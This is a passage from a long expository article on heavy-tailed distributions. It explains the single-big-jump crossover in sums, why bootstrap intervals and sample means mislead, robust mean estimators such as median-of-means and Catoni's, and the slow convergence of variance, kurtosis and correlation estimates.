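For very large n the first term on the right outweighs the others, which leaves

z ≈ √((α−2)·log n), or x ≈ √((α−2)·n·log n).

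Most large sums below this crossover come from many small contributions, while most above it come from a single big jump. Near the crossover, either mechanism can be responsible. The crossover's distance from the centre, measured in standard deviations, grows only as the square root of log n, so doubling it requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The crossover is also closer to the centre when α is close to 2.

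The short formula is inaccurate at realistic sample sizes because log z is not negligible there. For the Student-t with α = 3, it gives a crossover at 2.6 standard deviations for n = 1,000 and 3.7 for n = 1,000,000. Solving the full equation with the exact Gaussian tail gives 3.6 and 4.6. Berger and colleagues' sharper condition, which includes an additional term in log log n, gives 3.5 and 4.5.

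### The Student-t with α = 3

Bouchaud and Potters, in *Theory of Financial Risk*, work through this distribution because it has a finite variance and a simple formula for sums. Scaled to variance 1, its density far out is close to 2/(πx⁴), so P(X > x) ≈ 2/(3πx³), or 0.212/x³. The jump term at z standard deviations is therefore about

0.212/(z³√n).

The table compares it with the Gaussian term, which doesn't depend on n.

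| Standard deviations above the mean | Gaussian term | Jump term, n = 1,000 | Jump term, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 127,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 302,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 589,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1 million |

Even with a million summands, the sum is about a thousand times more likely to exceed six standard deviations than the Gaussian model implies. Bouchaud and Potters conclude that for this many summands the Gaussian approximation is acceptable only up to three or four standard deviations. This is consistent with the table, where the jump term adds only about a tenth to the Gaussian probability at four standard deviations.

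This is consistent with the central limit theorem. The tail of the sum keeps its x^(−3) shape at every n, but as n grows it moves outwards and contains less of the total probability. Bouchaud and Potters show that the probability of landing in the non-Gaussian region shrinks like n^(−(α−2)/2)/(log n)^(α/2). An ordinary histogram of simulated sums therefore looks Gaussian. *Everything you wanted to know about Data Analysis and Fitting* (2012) plots such sums for a distribution with no finite moments above the second, using a logarithmic vertical scale. On a linear scale, the excess weight in the tails would be invisible.

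The same formula gives the number of summands needed for the Gaussian tail to be correct within a factor of two. This happens when the jump term has fallen to the size of the Gaussian term, so

√n = 0.212/(z³·[1 − Φ(z)]).

The result is 34 summands at three standard deviations, about 11,000 at four and about 35 million at five. These leading-order estimates are too low. The rest of the sum also fluctuates, so a jump that falls short of x can still be enough to take the sum past it. Fushiya and Kusuoka proved that well beyond the crossover this multiplies the jump term by about 1 + α(α+1)/(2z²), which is 1.24 for α = 3 and z = 5. Closer to the centre, the correction is larger and can be calculated from Bouchaud and Potters' formula for the characteristic function of the sum (the expected value of e^(itS), which determines the whole distribution).

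For comparison, the table includes the thin-tailed exponential distribution, whose sums follow a known gamma distribution.

| Standard deviations above the mean | Exponential | Student-t, α = 3, leading order | Student-t, α = 3, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 100 | 34 | about 100 |
| 4 | about 800 | 11,000 | about 35,000 |
| 5 | about 3,000 | 35 million | about 66 million |

The correction also moves the crossover inwards, to about 3.4 standard deviations for n = 1,000 and 4.5 for n = 1,000,000.

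At three standard deviations, the skewness of the exponential distorts the Gaussian approximation as much as the fat tails of the Student-t do. Further out, the two errors diverge quickly. Bouchaud and Potters explain the difference by how fast the Gaussian region widens with the number of summands, n. If all moments are finite, the region extends to roughly n^(1/6) standard deviations for a skewed distribution and n^(1/4) for a symmetric one, ignoring constant factors. For a million summands, these are 10 and 32. For a power law, the region widens only as √(log n), which is 3.7 for a million summands.

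A 95% interval for a mean depends on the sum's behaviour about two standard deviations out, where a sum of Student-t variables with α = 3 is close to Gaussian after only a few dozen summands. But the chance of a loss that occurs once in 100,000 periods depends on the sum's behaviour beyond four standard deviations, where getting that close takes tens of thousands.

### What the Berry–Esseen bound covers

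Andrew Berry and Carl-Gustav Esseen found their bound independently in the early 1940s. Written out for i.i.d. observations with mean 0 and variance 1, it states that at every z

|P(S_n > z√n) − [1 − Φ(z)]| ≤ K·ρ/√n,

where ρ = E|X|³ and K is a constant that later work has brought below 0.48.

The third moment enters through the characteristic function of a single observation, which near t = 0 equals 1 − t²/2 plus a remainder of at most ρ|t|³/6. Dividing the sum by √n replaces t with t/√n, and adding n observations multiplies the remainder by n. The total is

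n·ρ·(|t|/√n)³/6 = ρ|t|³/(6√n),

which is where the rate 1/√n comes from.

If α is between 2 and 3, ρ is infinite and the remainder is of order |t|^α. The same steps give n·(|t|/√n)^α, so the error falls only like n^(−(α−2)/2). The jump term falls at the same rate at a fixed z. Fushiya and Kusuoka's expansion of the distribution for a fat right tail and a thinner left one includes terms of this order and leaves a strictly smaller error. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data at α = 2.5 and about a million times as much at α = 2.1.

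The Student-t with α = 3 lies exactly on the boundary, so the bound doesn't cover it. Its error still falls like 1/√n, because its characteristic function has a remainder close to |t|³/3. The largest error at any z is about 0.11/√n, which is 0.02 for 30 summands and 0.0035 for 1,000. By this standard the approximation is good at quite small sample sizes.

However, 0.0035 is more than 100 times the Gaussian probability of exceeding four standard deviations, which is 0.00003. An error that is negligible near the centre can be much larger than the probability of a rare event. The Berry–Esseen bound has this weakness even for thin-tailed data. When the variance is 1, ρ is at least 1, so even with the best known constant, the bound for a million observations is at least 0.0005. At four standard deviations, this bound would allow any true probability from zero to about 16 times the Gaussian one.

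Chong and Borovkov point out that many applications need a small relative error instead. When the third moment is finite, the relative error vanishes as n grows for all x up to any fixed fraction of √(n·log n). That limit is nearly the same as the crossover for α just above 3. If both tails are at least exponentially thin, the relative error vanishes over a much wider range, up to just short of n^(2/3).

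### Why a cap does not restore fast convergence

A ceiling on losses makes every moment finite, so the classical central limit theorem applies. In 1994 the physicists Rosario Mantegna and Eugene Stanley showed that the sum can still converge very slowly, in a paper called *Stochastic Process with Ultraslow Convergence to a Gaussian*. They took a symmetric stable distribution with α below 2 and removed all values beyond a cutoff of ±ℓ. They called a sum of such variables a truncated Lévy flight. In a later article, *Modeling of Financial Data*, they remark that about ten summands are generally enough for convergence to a Gaussian. But in their simulations of the truncated variable, the density of the sum at zero stayed close to the value for the untruncated stable distribution when there were few summands, and approached the Gaussian value only as more were added.

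Until n is large enough for some observations to come near the cutoff, the cutoff has almost no effect on the sum. The largest of n observations is typically of order n^(1/α) times the scale of a single one. It reaches a cutoff of ℓ scale units when n is about

n* ≈ ℓ^α.

The kurtosis gives the same answer. With a cutoff at ℓ, the second moment grows like ℓ^(2−α) and the fourth like ℓ^(4−α), so the kurtosis grows like ℓ^(4−α)/ℓ^(2(2−α)) = ℓ^α. Summing n observations divides the excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3) by n, so the excess stays large until n is well above ℓ^α.

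For α = 1.5, n* is about 1,000 if the cutoff is 100 times the typical size, and about a million if it is 10,000 times. Below n*, sums spread like n^(1/α), as if the variance were infinite. Above n*, Bouchaud and Potters estimate that the Gaussian region extends to about (n/n*)^(1/4) standard deviations, so reaching four standard deviations takes at least 256 times n* observations. A cutoff far above anything in the record improves neither the Gaussian approximation nor the estimate of the mean.

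The form of the cutoff makes little difference. *Financial Modeling and Option Theory with the Truncated Levy Process* uses a gradual exponential cutoff and finds that n* depends on the cutoff's position in the same way. *Truncated Lévy Flights and Weak Ergodicity Breaking* (2012) applies the same approach to a one-sided version, in a physical model of interacting particles. Mantegna and Stanley used the truncated flight to describe market prices. In their account, the centre of the distribution of price changes keeps its stable, non-Gaussian shape over intervals of up to about 1,000 trading minutes, and becomes Gaussian only gradually over much longer ones.

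Chong and Borovkov studied caps for α above 2, with an insurance contract in mind in which an insurer pays its customers' claims each month up to a limit M and a reinsurer pays the rest. A month whose claims exceed M counts as exactly M, which statisticians call censoring. Chong and Borovkov assume that M is far above the crossover.

As long as x is clearly below M, the chance that the insurer's total exceeds x is still close to n·P(X > x), despite the cap. It takes two large months for the total to exceed a level between M and 2M, and three for a level between 2M and 3M. Each additional large month multiplies the probability by a small factor, of the order of n·P(X > M).

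For 1,000 Student-t observations with α = 3 and variance 1, a cap of 300 on each observation is about 9.5 standard deviations of the sum. The chance that the sum exceeds 200 is about 1 in 38,000 with or without the cap. The chance that it exceeds 600 is about 1 in a million without the cap and roughly 1 in 50 billion with it. Such a contract protects the insurer very well against totals well above the limit, but not against totals below it that are still far beyond the Gaussian range.

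### One formula for centre, crossover and tail

Nagaev's approximation is least accurate near the crossover, where the two mechanisms mix. Burov (2026), in *A Gaussian-Remainder Hierarchy for Sums of Random Variables with Big-Jump Statistics*, derived a formula that works better there and needs little computation. Let p be the density of one observation and G_n the Gaussian density with the mean and variance of a sum of n observations. The density of the sum is then approximately

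n·(p ∗ G_(n−1))(x) − (n−1)·G_n(x),

where ∗ denotes convolution, the operation that gives the density of a sum of two independent variables. The first part treats one observation exactly and the other n − 1 as Gaussian, and counts this n times because any observation could be the exceptional one. Near the centre, each of the n copies is close to the full Gaussian density, so the formula subtracts n − 1 of them. Far out the Gaussian densities vanish and n·p(x) remains, which is the single big jump. Because the convolution lets the rest of the sum fluctuate around the jump, it also includes the kind of correction that Fushiya and Kusuoka found.

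The formula is the start of an exact expansion, whose next term treats two observations exactly. Burov tested both versions on a symmetric power law with α = 3 and n = 100. The one-observation formula followed the exact density from the centre to the far tail, and the two-observation formula reduced the remaining error, most of which was near the crossover. For a stretched exponential, whose tail falls faster than any power but more slowly than an exponential, the one-observation formula fell below the exact density near the crossover at n = 500, and the two-observation formula removed only part of the gap. The error was hard to see in a plot of the densities and became clear only in a plot of their ratio.

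Burov's approach assumes a finite variance and a known p. Burov also discusses two recent papers that improve the approximation for stretched exponentials in particular ranges. N. R. Smith (2025) improves it around the transition between the two mechanisms, and Bassanoni and Hamdi (2026) improve it from the far tail inwards. For an analyst, the harder problem is usually finding p, because all these formulas take the tail of a single observation as given, and α is difficult to estimate from a small sample.

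### Thirty Finnish lakes

These formulas are unnecessary when the full list of values is available. Entropic Thoughts' *It Takes Long to Become Gaussian* gives the example of a researcher who will study 30 randomly chosen Finnish lakes and has a budget for 7,000 square kilometres. Using the mean and standard deviation of the lake areas, the central limit theorem gives a 0.4% chance of exceeding the budget. Drawing many random sets of 30 from the actual areas gives 1.4%, more than three times as high. The estimates differ this much even though the budget is only about 2.7 standard deviations above the expected total and the histogram of totals looks close to a Gaussian curve.

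The blog's examples show that 30 observations can be too few even for a moderately rare event, but they don't show how common the problem is, because they were chosen for their expected fat tails. The blog makes the same comparison for the chance that the next 30 armed conflicts will kill more than 250,000 people a year, which is 2.5% by the Gaussian formula and 4.8% by resampling. The resampled figure for the lakes is reliable because the list already includes the largest lakes in Finland. But future conflicts may be larger than any on record, and resampling can't draw those, so even 4.8% may be too low.

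## Why most small samples understate the mean, and what better methods can repair

A record that lacks the largest possible war makes forecasts of extreme totals too low, and it usually makes the sample mean too low as well. Most samples from a one-sided fat-tailed distribution have a mean moderately below the true mean, while a few have a mean far above it. The sample mean is still unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples equals the true mean, because the few large overshoots offset the many shortfalls. This holds for every distribution with a finite mean.

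### Unbiased but usually too low

The true mean of a Pareto variable is μ = α·x_m/(α − 1), so the chance that a single observation falls below it is

P(X < μ) = 1 − ((α − 1)/α)^α.

Averaging many observations reduces this imbalance but never removes it when α is below 2. In that range, the sample mean of one-sided data approaches a stable distribution with exactly 1/α of its probability below its mean.

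| α | One observation below the true mean | Sample mean below the true mean, as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 67% |
| 1.16 | 90% | 86% |

The imbalance in the first column of percentages also occurs without fat tails, since 63% of exponential observations fall below their mean. With fat tails, it lasts longer as the sample grows. With 100 observations, the sample mean is too low in 51% of exponential samples and in about 55% of Pareto samples with α = 3. For the "80/20" case of α = 1.16, six samples in seven are too low however much data the analyst collects. The remaining samples overshoot on average by about six times the average shortfall of the others, so the errors still cancel.

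Taleb simulated samples of 100 and 1,000 Pareto observations with α = 1.2 and found that the sample mean was too low. Strictly, this is a gap between the typical sample mean and the average across samples, though Taleb calls it a bias. The gap still matters to an analyst with a single record, who is more likely to have a typical sample than a rare one whose high mean offsets the others.

### The mean beyond the largest observation

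Let K be the largest of n observations. The hidden tail is the part of the distribution beyond K, and in a Pareto distribution it contributes

∫ x·α·x_m^α·x^(−α−1) dx, from K to infinity, = μ·(x_m/K)^(α−1)

to the true mean. The probability of exceeding K is p = (x_m/K)^α. The hidden tail's share of the mean is therefore

p^b, with b = (α − 1)/α.

A tail with 1% of the probability accounts for 4.6% of the mean when α = 3 (b = 2/3), but 53% when α = 1.16 (b = 0.138).

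The value of p varies from sample to sample, but, as Taleb points out, the way it varies depends only on n and not on how fat the tail is. For any continuous distribution p has the density n(1 − p)^(n−1) and averages 1/(n + 1). Averaging p^b over this density gives the expected share of the mean in the hidden tail:

E[p^b] = Γ(1+b)·Γ(n+1)/Γ(n+1+b) ≈ Γ(1+b)·n^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

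| α | n = 30 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 4% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 16% | 9% | 3% | 0.9% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 19% | 9% | 4% |
| 1.16 | 58% | 50% | 36% | 26% |

The sample mean has no shortfall on average, so these shares do not measure its average shortfall. The next observation has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding all n earlier ones, and if it does, it is the largest of n + 1. The hidden tail's expected contribution to the mean is therefore the expected value of the largest of n + 1 observations, divided by n + 1. This is almost the same as the largest observation's expected contribution to the sample mean. The largest observation therefore makes up for the hidden tail on average, but it may not do so in a typical sample.

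In a sample of 100 observations whose maximum is at its median (half of all such samples have a larger one), the hidden tail above the maximum holds 3.6% of the true mean when α = 3. The largest observation contributes 3.5%, and the expected sample mean is 99.6% of the true mean. When α = 1.16, the hidden tail holds half of the true mean, but the largest observation contributes only 10%, so the expected sample mean is 60% of the true mean. In the average over all samples, rare samples with an enormous maximum make up the missing 40%.

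### Why resampling cannot find the hidden tail

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a sample mean by drawing new samples of size n, with replacement, from the n observed values. Its usual justification is that the observed distribution resembles the true one. For probabilities, the resemblance holds even with fat tails, because the error in the observed frequency of exceeding a given level shrinks at the Gaussian rate. But a small error in a probability becomes a large error when multiplied by a very large loss. Taleb estimates that the historical distribution understates tail losses in US stock indices by a factor of 5 to 70.

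No resampled value can exceed the largest observed one, so the bootstrap in effect sets the contribution of larger values to the mean to zero. The resampled means also centre on the sample mean. If the sample mean is 60% of the true mean, the bootstrap distribution is centred at about 60% of the true mean too, and drawing more resamples doesn't correct this.

When the variance is infinite, the bootstrap also gets the spread of the sample mean wrong. With a sample of 100 values, a resample leaves out the largest observation 37% of the time, includes it once 37% of the time and includes it at least twice 26% of the time. If that observation makes up much of the total, the resampled means form separate clumps, and the distance between them depends on that one value. The clumps merge as the sample grows if the variance is finite, but not if it is infinite, because the largest observation then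 stays comparable to the spread of the whole sum.

Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved this. As n grows, the bootstrap distribution of the suitably scaled mean converges to a random limit rather than a fixed one. Two analysts with separate samples from the same population would therefore get different estimates of the uncertainty, however large their samples. Knight (1989), in *On the Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, gave another proof, starting from a large-sample approximation to the bootstrap distribution.

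Subsampling, which draws resamples much smaller than n, restores convergence to the correct limit but gives a much wider confidence set, according to Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2013) in *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*. They study an alternative, the wild bootstrap, which keeps every observation and multiplies its deviation from the mean by a random weight. If the weights are random signs, the resulting distribution is always symmetric, so it can't reproduce the lopsided errors of one-sided data.

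### Intervals that miss too often

Even when the variance is finite, the ordinary 95% t-interval, which is built from the sample's standard deviation, can perform poorly. In *A More Robust t-Test*, Müller (2020) drew 20,000 samples from each of several populations and counted how often the interval missed the true mean. A correct interval would miss 5% of the time.

| Population | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 500 |
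|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Student-t, α = 3 | 4.7% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Log-normal | 10.0% | 8.2% | 5.9% |
| Pareto, α = 2.5 | 13.6% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| 95% narrow Gaussian, 5% log-normal | 18.8% | 15.4% | 9.6% |

The Student-t row shows that fat tails alone do little harm to the interval. The harm comes from having a fat tail on only one side. If that tail is on the right, a sample that misses the large values has a low mean and a low standard deviation, so its interval is too low and too short. With two equal tails, a missing extreme value is as likely to be negative as positive, so the interval stays centred on average.

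A bootstrap version of the interval reduced the miss rate for the Pareto population to 8.6% with 50 observations and 6.4% with 500. But Müller proved that for α between 2 and 3, the bootstrap's error shrinks no faster than that of the normal approximation. The normal approximation errs here mainly because the largest observation is occasionally comparable to the spread of the whole sum. In nearly every sample the largest observation is much smaller, so the resamples do not include the rare event that causes the error. For tails thin enough to have a finite third moment, the bootstrap does improve on the normal approximation.

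### No interval is valid for every distribution

A better formula for the interval can't solve this problem in general. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no useful confidence interval for a mean is valid without some restriction on the distribution.

Suppose losses in population A average 10. Population B is the same, except that one loss in 10,000 is 10 million, which raises the average to about 1,010. In 99% of samples of 100 from B, no such loss appears, and these samples look exactly like samples from A. For a method's intervals to cover the mean 95% of the time in every population, they must cover 1,010 when the data come from B, so they must also include 1,010 in at least 94% of samples from A. If the rare loss is 10 billion instead, the intervals must reach about a million. Because the rare loss can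 be made arbitrarily large, no finite interval can guarantee 95% coverage for every population.

*Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) restates the result: over all distributions with finite variance, any method that always produces a finite interval has a worst-case coverage of zero, not merely below 95%. Müller notes that assuming all moments are finite does not help. A known ceiling on losses rules out the endless sequence, but a ceiling of 10 million still allows population B, so the interval must still reach 1,010.

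This is consistent with the central limit theorem, which gives no sample size n at which its approximation becomes good. The required n has no upper limit across distributions with finite variance, so an analyst who knows only that the variance is finite can't tell whether a sample is large enough.

Hammouda and colleagues measured how much has to be assumed. Let δ be the permitted chance of missing the mean, and let q be the largest number between 0 and 1 such that values within √(nq/log(1/δ)) standard deviations of the mean supply at least a share q of the variance. A low q means that values too rare to rely on in a sample of this size supply most of the variance. The shortest interval that is valid for all distributions with at least this q has a length of the order of

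σ·√(log(1/δ)/(nq)),

as if the sample contained nq observations instead of n. For a Gaussian, q is practically 1. For a Pareto with α = 2.5 and δ = 5%, the definition gives a q of about 0.23 at n = 100 and 0.54 at n = 1,000. The effective sample sizes are thus about 23 and 540.

An analyst cannot determine q from the data, and Hammouda and colleagues proved that a lower limit for it has to come from outside the data. One of their constructions shows why. A component that makes up 1.5% of the population supplies an average of three observations in a sample of 200, but none in about 5% of such samples. When three do appear, they may look like errors next to the 197 ordinary values, but they belong to the population, and deleting them changes the quantity being estimated. In the researchers' simulations, an interval based on an assumed q of 0.25 kept its nominal coverage even when q was actually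 0.1, whereas the t-interval's coverage was too low.

### Median-of-means

Occasionally, one huge observation makes the plain mean far too high, a separate weakness that better estimators can repair. Median-of-means, which Arkadi Nemirovsky and David Yudin described in 1983, limits the influence of such an observation. The analyst splits the data into k blocks of equal size without looking at the values, averages each block and takes the median of the block averages.

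Suppose that 15 losses come from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1, so that the true mean is 3. With five blocks the calculation might look like this:

| Block | Losses | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2, 3.1, 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.1, 1.4, 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.5, 41.0, 1.3 | 14.6 |
| 4 | 2.0, 1.1, 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.8, 1.2, 2.7 | 1.9 |

The plain mean is 4.56, and the median of the block averages (the median-of-means) is 2.0. If the loss of 41 had been 410, the plain mean would be 29.2 and the median-of-means would still be 2.0. If that loss had been 2, the plain mean would be 1.96 and the median-of-means would be 1.9.

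Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give a short proof that the method works whenever the variance is finite. Let each block contain m = n/k observations. By Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large error using only the variance, each block average lies within 2σ/√m of the true mean with a probability of at least 3/4. The median can lie outside that range only if at least half of the blocks do. Since the blocks are independent, the chance of this is at most e^(−k/8). Choosing k = 8·log(1/δ), rounded up, gives an error of at most

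σ·√(32·log(1/δ)/n)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For δ = 5%, this takes 24 blocks, so the example with five is too small for a useful guarantee.

If we know only that the variance is finite, the error of the plain mean is guaranteed only to stay within Chebyshev's bound, σ/√(nδ), and some distributions come close to it. As δ, the allowed probability of a larger error, falls, that bound grows like 1/√δ, but the median-of-means bound grows only like √(log(1/δ)).

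### Catoni's estimator

The sample mean is the value θ for which the deviations X_i − θ add up to zero. The mathematician Olivier Catoni proposed in 2012 to compress each deviation before adding. A positive deviation x counts as

log(1 + x/λ + x²/(2λ²)),

and a negative one counts as the mirror image. The scale λ depends on σ, n and the desired confidence. A deviation of 1,000 times λ then counts as about 13, so it still pulls the estimate upwards, but only slightly.

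van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, compare the guarantees of these methods. The table converts them into multiples of σ/√n for large n, with the exact Gaussian figure for comparison.

| Chance of a larger error | Plain mean, Chebyshev | Median-of-means | Catoni | Plain mean, Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 9.8 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
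| 1% | 10 | 12.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 14.9 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 21 | 5.4 | 4.9 |

At the usual 95% level, the guarantee for median-of-means is weaker than Chebyshev's bound for the plain mean. It becomes stronger only when the permitted chance of failure is below about 0.6%, whatever the sample size. The constants in the guarantee come from a simple proof and overstate the typical error, but the comparison still shows that the method's advantage is in avoiding very rare, very large errors. Lugosi and Mendelson report that median-of-means is asymptotically Gaussian, with π/2 times the variance of the plain mean, if the third moment is finite (α > 3) and the number of blocks grows moderately with the sample size. It then needs 57% more data than the plain mean for the same accuracy.

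Catoni's guarantee is close to the Gaussian figure, but it requires knowing σ or an upper bound on it. Median-of-means and the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme observations before averaging, don't need σ. Jasper Lee and Paul Valiant showed in 2022 that an estimator can attain Catoni's constant without knowing σ, but only in the limit of large samples and high confidence. The analyst has to tune all these methods to a chosen confidence level, and no single estimator is best at every level without assuming more than a finite variance.

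Van Parys and Zwart also found that, if σ is known, a suitably designed estimator overshoots the mean by more than Δ with a probability of at most (1 + Δ²/σ²)^(−n/2). The same bound applies to undershooting by more than Δ. No estimator can make the worst-case probability shrink at a faster exponential rate as n grows. For 200 observations and a margin of 0.2σ, the bound is 2% on each side, whatever the distribution. Knowing σ is a strong assumption, though, because it limits how much the hidden tail can contribute to the mean.

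### The limit when the variance is infinite

Median-of-means still works when the variance is infinite, as long as some moment of an order p between 1 and 2 is finite. Let M = E|X − μ|^p. *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations*, a paper on setting prices between buyers and sellers, contains a convenient version of the bound. *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations* (2026) shows that with k blocks the error is at most

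16·M^(1/p)·(k/n)^((p−1)/p)

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−k/8). The analyst chooses only k and needs to know neither p nor M.

Lugosi and Mendelson state the matching limit, which comes from work with Luc Devroye and others. For any estimator there is a distribution with the same M on which, with a probability of at least δ, the error exceeds

M^(1/p)·(log(2/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p).

The proof relies on values that a sample happens not to contain. It compares two populations, one in which 1.84% of the values are +c and one in which 1.84% are −c, with all other values zero. About 16% of samples of 100 contain only zeros, whichever population they come from. Given such a sample, any estimator of the mean must give the same answer for both populations, so it is wrong by at least 0.0184·c for at least one of them.

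Since p must be below the tail exponent α, the power of n in these bounds is just under 1 − 1/α, the same rate as for the plain mean. At α = 1.5, halving the error still takes about eight times as much data. An analyst willing to assume the exact shape of the tail can do better by fitting it.

Better methods improve on the plain mean by reducing its rare, very large errors. At α = 1.5, the error that the plain mean exceeds once in 10,000 samples is about 20 times the error it exceeds once in 100. The bound on the median-of-means error rises by only about 26% between those two levels. Van Parys and Zwart proved that the best known constant for Catoni-type estimators, from papers of 2020 and 2022, cannot be improved for infinite variance at high confidence. *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (2025) reports that Anders Kock and David Preinerstorfer extended the guarantees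 for the winsorised mean to infinite variance and partly corrupted data. The winsorised mean pulls extreme values in to a cut-off instead of discarding them. *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance* (2026) cites a 2023 proof that median-of-means is, up to a constant factor, close to the best possible method for each particular distribution, not only in the worst case.

### What robust estimators leave out

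These estimators don't make the typical underestimate less likely, and for one-sided data they can make it more likely. When α = 1.5 and the blocks are large, about two thirds of the block averages are too low, so the median of 25 such averages is too low in 96% of samples, compared with 67% for the plain mean. Any method that only reduces the largest values has the same problem. Its estimate is never above the plain mean and sometimes below it, and because the plain mean is correct on average, the estimate must be too low on average.

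The actuaries of the US National Flood Insurance Program gave 2005, the year of Hurricane Katrina, a weight of 1% in their historical average, according to *Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Cooke and Nieboer, 2011). They wanted to reflect that year's losses "without allowing them to overwhelm the pre-Katrina experience of the Program". In a plain average of the 29 years of claims that Cooke and Nieboer studied, each year would count for 3.4%. The lower weight makes premiums steadier and amounts to assuming that such a year comes once a century. That may be correct, but 29 years of claims can't establish it. If such years come more often, the premiums are too low.

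Müller's test is meant for observations that are extreme but genuine, and it allows for the hidden tail. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models maxima and values above a high threshold. It sets aside the eight largest and eight smallest observations and treats each group as the end of an approximately Pareto tail of unknown position, scale and shape. The average of the remaining observations is close to Gaussian, but removing the extremes shifts it by an amount that the tail model implies. The test rejects a proposed value for the true mean only if the middle of the data and the two tails together make it implausible.

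For the Pareto population with α = 2.5, the resulting 95% interval missed the true mean 5.2% of the time with 50 observations and 4.1% with 500, compared with 13.6% and 7.9% for the t-interval. For Gaussian data, it was about 10% longer than the t-interval at n = 50 and no longer than the t-interval at n = 500. For the symmetric Student-t with α = 3, where the t-interval already works, it was about 40% longer at n = 50.

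The method requires a finite variance and at least 50 observations (a version that uses the four most extreme values on each side needs 25). It also assumes that the largest observations come from the same tail as the values beyond them. In the population that is 95% narrow Gaussian and 5% log-normal, a sample of 50 contains 2.5 log-normal observations on average, and one sample in 13 contains none. Müller's interval missed that population's true mean 12.2% of the time.

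## Why variance, kurtosis and the tail exponent need still more data

When α = 3, the mean is fairly easy to estimate: 44 Student-t observations do the work of 30 Gaussian ones. The variance of the same data is much harder to estimate, because it is a mean of squares, and squaring fattens the tail. If P(|X| > x) ≈ C·x^(−α), then

P(X² > y) = P(|X| > √y) ≈ C·y^(−α/2),

so squaring halves the tail exponent. For α = 3 the squares have an exponent of 1.5, which gives them a finite mean and an infinite variance. Their average settles only as n^(−(1−1/1.5)), or n^(−1/3), and halving the error of the sample variance takes eight times as much data instead of four.

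With 1,000 observations from a Student-t distribution with α = 3, the sample variance misses the true variance by 19% on average. With 10,000 observations, the average error is 9%. For Gaussian data, the average errors at those sample sizes are 3.6% and 1.1%. Bringing the average error down to 10% takes about 7,000 Student-t observations but only about 130 Gaussian ones.

The symmetry of the Student-t keeps the ordinary confidence interval for its mean accurate, but it doesn't do the same for the variance. Squares are all positive, so the sample variance has lopsided errors, like the mean of one-sided data. It falls below the true variance in about two samples in three, and in a sample of 1,000 the hidden tail holds 15% of the true variance on average.

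Kurtosis depends on the fourth power of the data, which has a tail exponent of α/4. The table gives how much more data is needed, in the long run, to halve the error of each estimate.

| α | Sample mean | Sample variance | Sample kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4 times | 32 times | no finite true value |
| 3 | 4 times | 8 times | no finite true value |
| 3.5 | 4 times | 5 times | no finite true value |
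| 5 | 4 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| 6 | 4 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 10 | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |

### Correlation

A sample correlation is a covariance (an average of products) divided by two standard deviations. If two variables tend to take their extreme values together, their product also has a tail exponent of α/2, and the covariance converges as slowly as the variance. If they are independent, the product keeps the exponent α, so the covariance converges at the usual rate when α is above 2.

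Suppose two markets have uncorrelated daily returns with a standard deviation of 1, and both fall by 20 on one day in a sample of 1,000 days. That day adds 400 to the sum of products, which would otherwise be near zero, and 400 to each sum of squares, which would otherwise be about 1,000. The sample correlation becomes 400/1,400, or 0.29, about nine times its usual standard error. If one market had risen by 20 instead, the correlation would be −0.29. With a tail exponent of α = 3, a return of that size appears in about one in 20 samples of 1,000 days.

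If α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite and the correlation has no true value in the ordinary sense, but every sample gives a number between −1 and 1. Cooke and Nieboer make the same point about regression coefficients, which are covariances divided by variances. Software always reports a coefficient, but it can vary widely from sample to sample if neither the covariance nor the variance converges. Taleb rejects correlation, regression and standard deviation altogether for economic data, which is too strong for α = 3, where the variance is finite and can be estimated from a large sample. Tests of a regression slope can also be much more reliable than estimates of a variance, as they were in Randahl's simulations with strongly skewed data.

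### Kurtosis and a single day

For α between 2 and 4, the sample kurtosis grows roughly like n^(4/α − 1). At α = 3 this is n^(1/3), so eight times as much data typically doubles the kurtosis. A published figure therefore depends mainly on the length of the record and the largest value in it.

Taleb measured how much of the fourth moment comes from one observation, using closing prices up to August 2008 for stock indices, currencies, interest rates and commodities. For each market, he raised every daily log return to the fourth power and divided the largest result by the total. In 56 years of S&P 500 data, the crash of October 1987 accounted for 79% of the total. The largest daily move accounted for 94% for silver over 46 years, 72% for Japan's Nikkei index over 23 years and 20% for Germany's DAX over 18 years. For 10,000 Gaussian observations, the expected share is about 0.8%.

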